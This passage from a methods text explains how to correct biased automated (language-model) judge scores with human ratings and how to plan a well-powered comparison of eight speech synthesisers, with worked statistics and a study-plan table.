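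The paper's main example uses 860 student essays on four topics. Six language models scored each essay's writing quality from 1 to 5, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, this average agreed well with trained human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). A researcher who relied on this agreement and tested the automated scores directly would have found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). Three of the six pairs of topics would still have differed significantly after Holm correction.

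The human scores for all 860 essays did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The language models had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06. After correction with the 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference in the models' scores was no longer significant (p = 0.31). With a ρ² of 0.42 and an average of 215 essays per topic, combining the 30 human scores with the models' scores gave the same precision as 30 / [1 − 0.42 × (1 − 30/215)], or about 47, human scores alone.

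Even the equivalent of 47 ratings per topic can reliably detect only differences of about 0.58 standard deviations or more between two topics in a single test, so the corrected result alone could not have ruled out a moderate difference. The full set of human scores is much better evidence that the original finding was spurious. Arawjo also repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of the 30 essays. The corrected overall test was significant in 5% of them, about the rate expected if the topics did not differ.

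The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, uncorrected scores were most likely to produce a false positive when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A plausible explanation is that a judge at that level has too little random error to mask a small, consistent bias.

Correcting a judge's bias can also reveal a difference that the bias hid. In a simulated example, a judge that rewarded length gave two writing styles almost the same score, although the plainer one was truly better by 1.5 points out of 25. With 15 human ratings per style, the corrected estimate of the difference was 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Correction reversed the verdict in about 63% of repeated simulations, so 15 ratings were often too few.

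The method depends on good human ratings. The developer must choose the rated outputs at random and, for a paired comparison, use the same items for every system. She must also tune the judge on other data, or the judge will look more accurate on the rated outputs than it is on the rest. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-rated outputs per system.

von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, seem to promise more from a weaker metric. They considered ratings that classify each output as adequate or inadequate. By their calculations, detecting a difference of 2 percentage points takes 5,000 human ratings per system, or 2,500 human ratings plus 10,000 from a metric that is right 70% of the time.

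These figures match a calculation that treats the metric's accuracy as known exactly. Each automatic rating then counts as (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16 human ratings, so 10,000 of them add the equivalent of 1,600 human ratings. In practice, the developer has to estimate the accuracy from human ratings, separately for each system, because von Däniken and colleagues found that it varied between systems. If half of the outputs are adequate, an accuracy of 70% corresponds to a ρ² of 0.16. Under the formula for prediction-powered inference, combining 2,500 human ratings with the automatic ones is then equivalent to having about 2,850 human ratings, a gain of 14%.

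In one translation example with 100 human ratings per system, the smallest measurable difference was 13.1 percentage points. Adding 10,000 scores from SacreBLEU, a metric based on word overlap, reduced it only to 12.0. Even a billion more would not have helped, because 527 human-rated translations per system left the metric's accuracy too uncertain. "Measurable" here means just large enough to be statistically significant, which gives a power of only about 50%. Detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power takes about 9,800 human ratings per system.

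A good enough automated judge for gesture may not exist yet. Nagy and colleagues found that RAG-Gesture had the best score on an automatic measure of how well motion follows the beat of speech, but the lowest score when people judged how well its motion fit the speech.

### A study plan for eight systems

Suppose the developer now wants to compare eight speech synthesisers, including her own, and publish which ones differ in naturalness. She collects ratings, since each one counts in all seven of a system's comparisons. Her written plan contains these decisions:

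| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Smallest difference that matters | 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Family of tests | All 28 pairs, for one question about naturalness |
| Correction | Shaffer's procedure, with a total error rate of 5% |
| Items | 200 sentences, each read by all eight systems |
| Raters | 200 people who pass the attention checks |
| Judgments | Eight sentences per rater in all eight versions, which makes 1,600 ratings per system and 12,800 in total |
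| Main analysis | Linear mixed model with rater×system and item×system variation |
| Stopping rule | One check after 100 raters and 100 sentences, then a final test after 200 of each |

She chooses 0.20 points because a smaller improvement would not justify replacing her current system. Shaffer's procedure, which Arawjo recommends for comparing all pairs, is a version of Holm's with somewhat looser thresholds, which are possible because some combinations of results cannot occur. If even one of the 28 pairs truly differs, at most 21 pairs can be exactly equal, so after the first significant result Shaffer's procedure divides the error rate by 21, while Holm's divides it by 27.

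She allows a 0.5% risk of any false positive at the early check and 4.5% at the end. For planning, she uses the Bonferroni threshold for the final test, 0.045/28 = 0.0016, which corresponds to 3.16 standard errors. Adding 0.84 for 80% power gives a multiplier of 4.00. With the variances used earlier (0.05 for rater×system, 0.10 for item×system and 0.80 for error), the variance of the difference between two systems is

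2 × [0.05/200 + 0.10/200 + 0.80/1,600] = 0.0025

The standard error is 0.05, so the smallest detectable difference is 4.00 × 0.05 = 0.20 points, as required. If each clip takes eight seconds to play and rate, a session lasts about nine minutes, or 12 minutes with instructions and checks. The study needs about 40 hours of paid time, plus the sessions of people who fail the checks.

The result depends on the assumed variances. If the true item×system variance is 0.20, the smallest detectable difference rises to 0.24 points. A pilot with other systems can reveal a variance this high before the main study, and adding sentences would then help. Arawjo shows how much the number of items can matter. In a test of eight prompts for a language model, which involves 28 comparisons, corrected intervals ruled out the worst prompt in 3% of samples with 20 items and 97% of samples with 80.

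At the early check, the standard error is 0.071, and two systems have to differ by about 0.27 points for the difference to be significant. If a system differs significantly from all seven others, its rank is settled and the remaining raters don't need to hear it, which saves 800 ratings. The highest- and lowest-scoring systems stay in the study regardless, so that range-equalising bias doesn't shift the scores of the others. Every remaining system gets its planned 1,600 ratings. The developer doesn't move the saved ratings to close pairs, because the final test assumes a sample size that doesn't depend on the early results.

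She also plans to fit an ordinal model as a check and leaves automated scores out of the main analysis. She could add an automated judge to a later study if ρ² is at least 0.4 within each system in a pilot.

If she needed only the seven comparisons with her own system, the same design could detect a difference of 0.18 points. Alternatively, she could keep the target of 0.20 and collect about a fifth fewer judgments, with proportionally fewer raters and sentences. She has to decide this before the data arrive.

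For pairs that do not differ significantly, she plans equivalence tests with the same margin of 0.20 points. After correction for 28 pairs, a pair passes only if its observed difference is below about 0.05 points. She will report pairs that pass neither test as undecided.

Her report will give the dated plan, the exact question, the number of people excluded and the outcome of the early check. For all 28 pairs, it will list the difference, its confidence interval, and the raw and adjusted p-values. It will also state the estimated variances and the smallest detectable difference they imply. Publishing the anonymised ratings with a code for each rater and sentence would let readers repeat the analysis with another model. If she uses an automated judge, Arawjo's checklist also includes the judge's exact version and prompt, how she chose the outputs for human rating, the judge's correlation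 with the human scores, and the effective number of human ratings.
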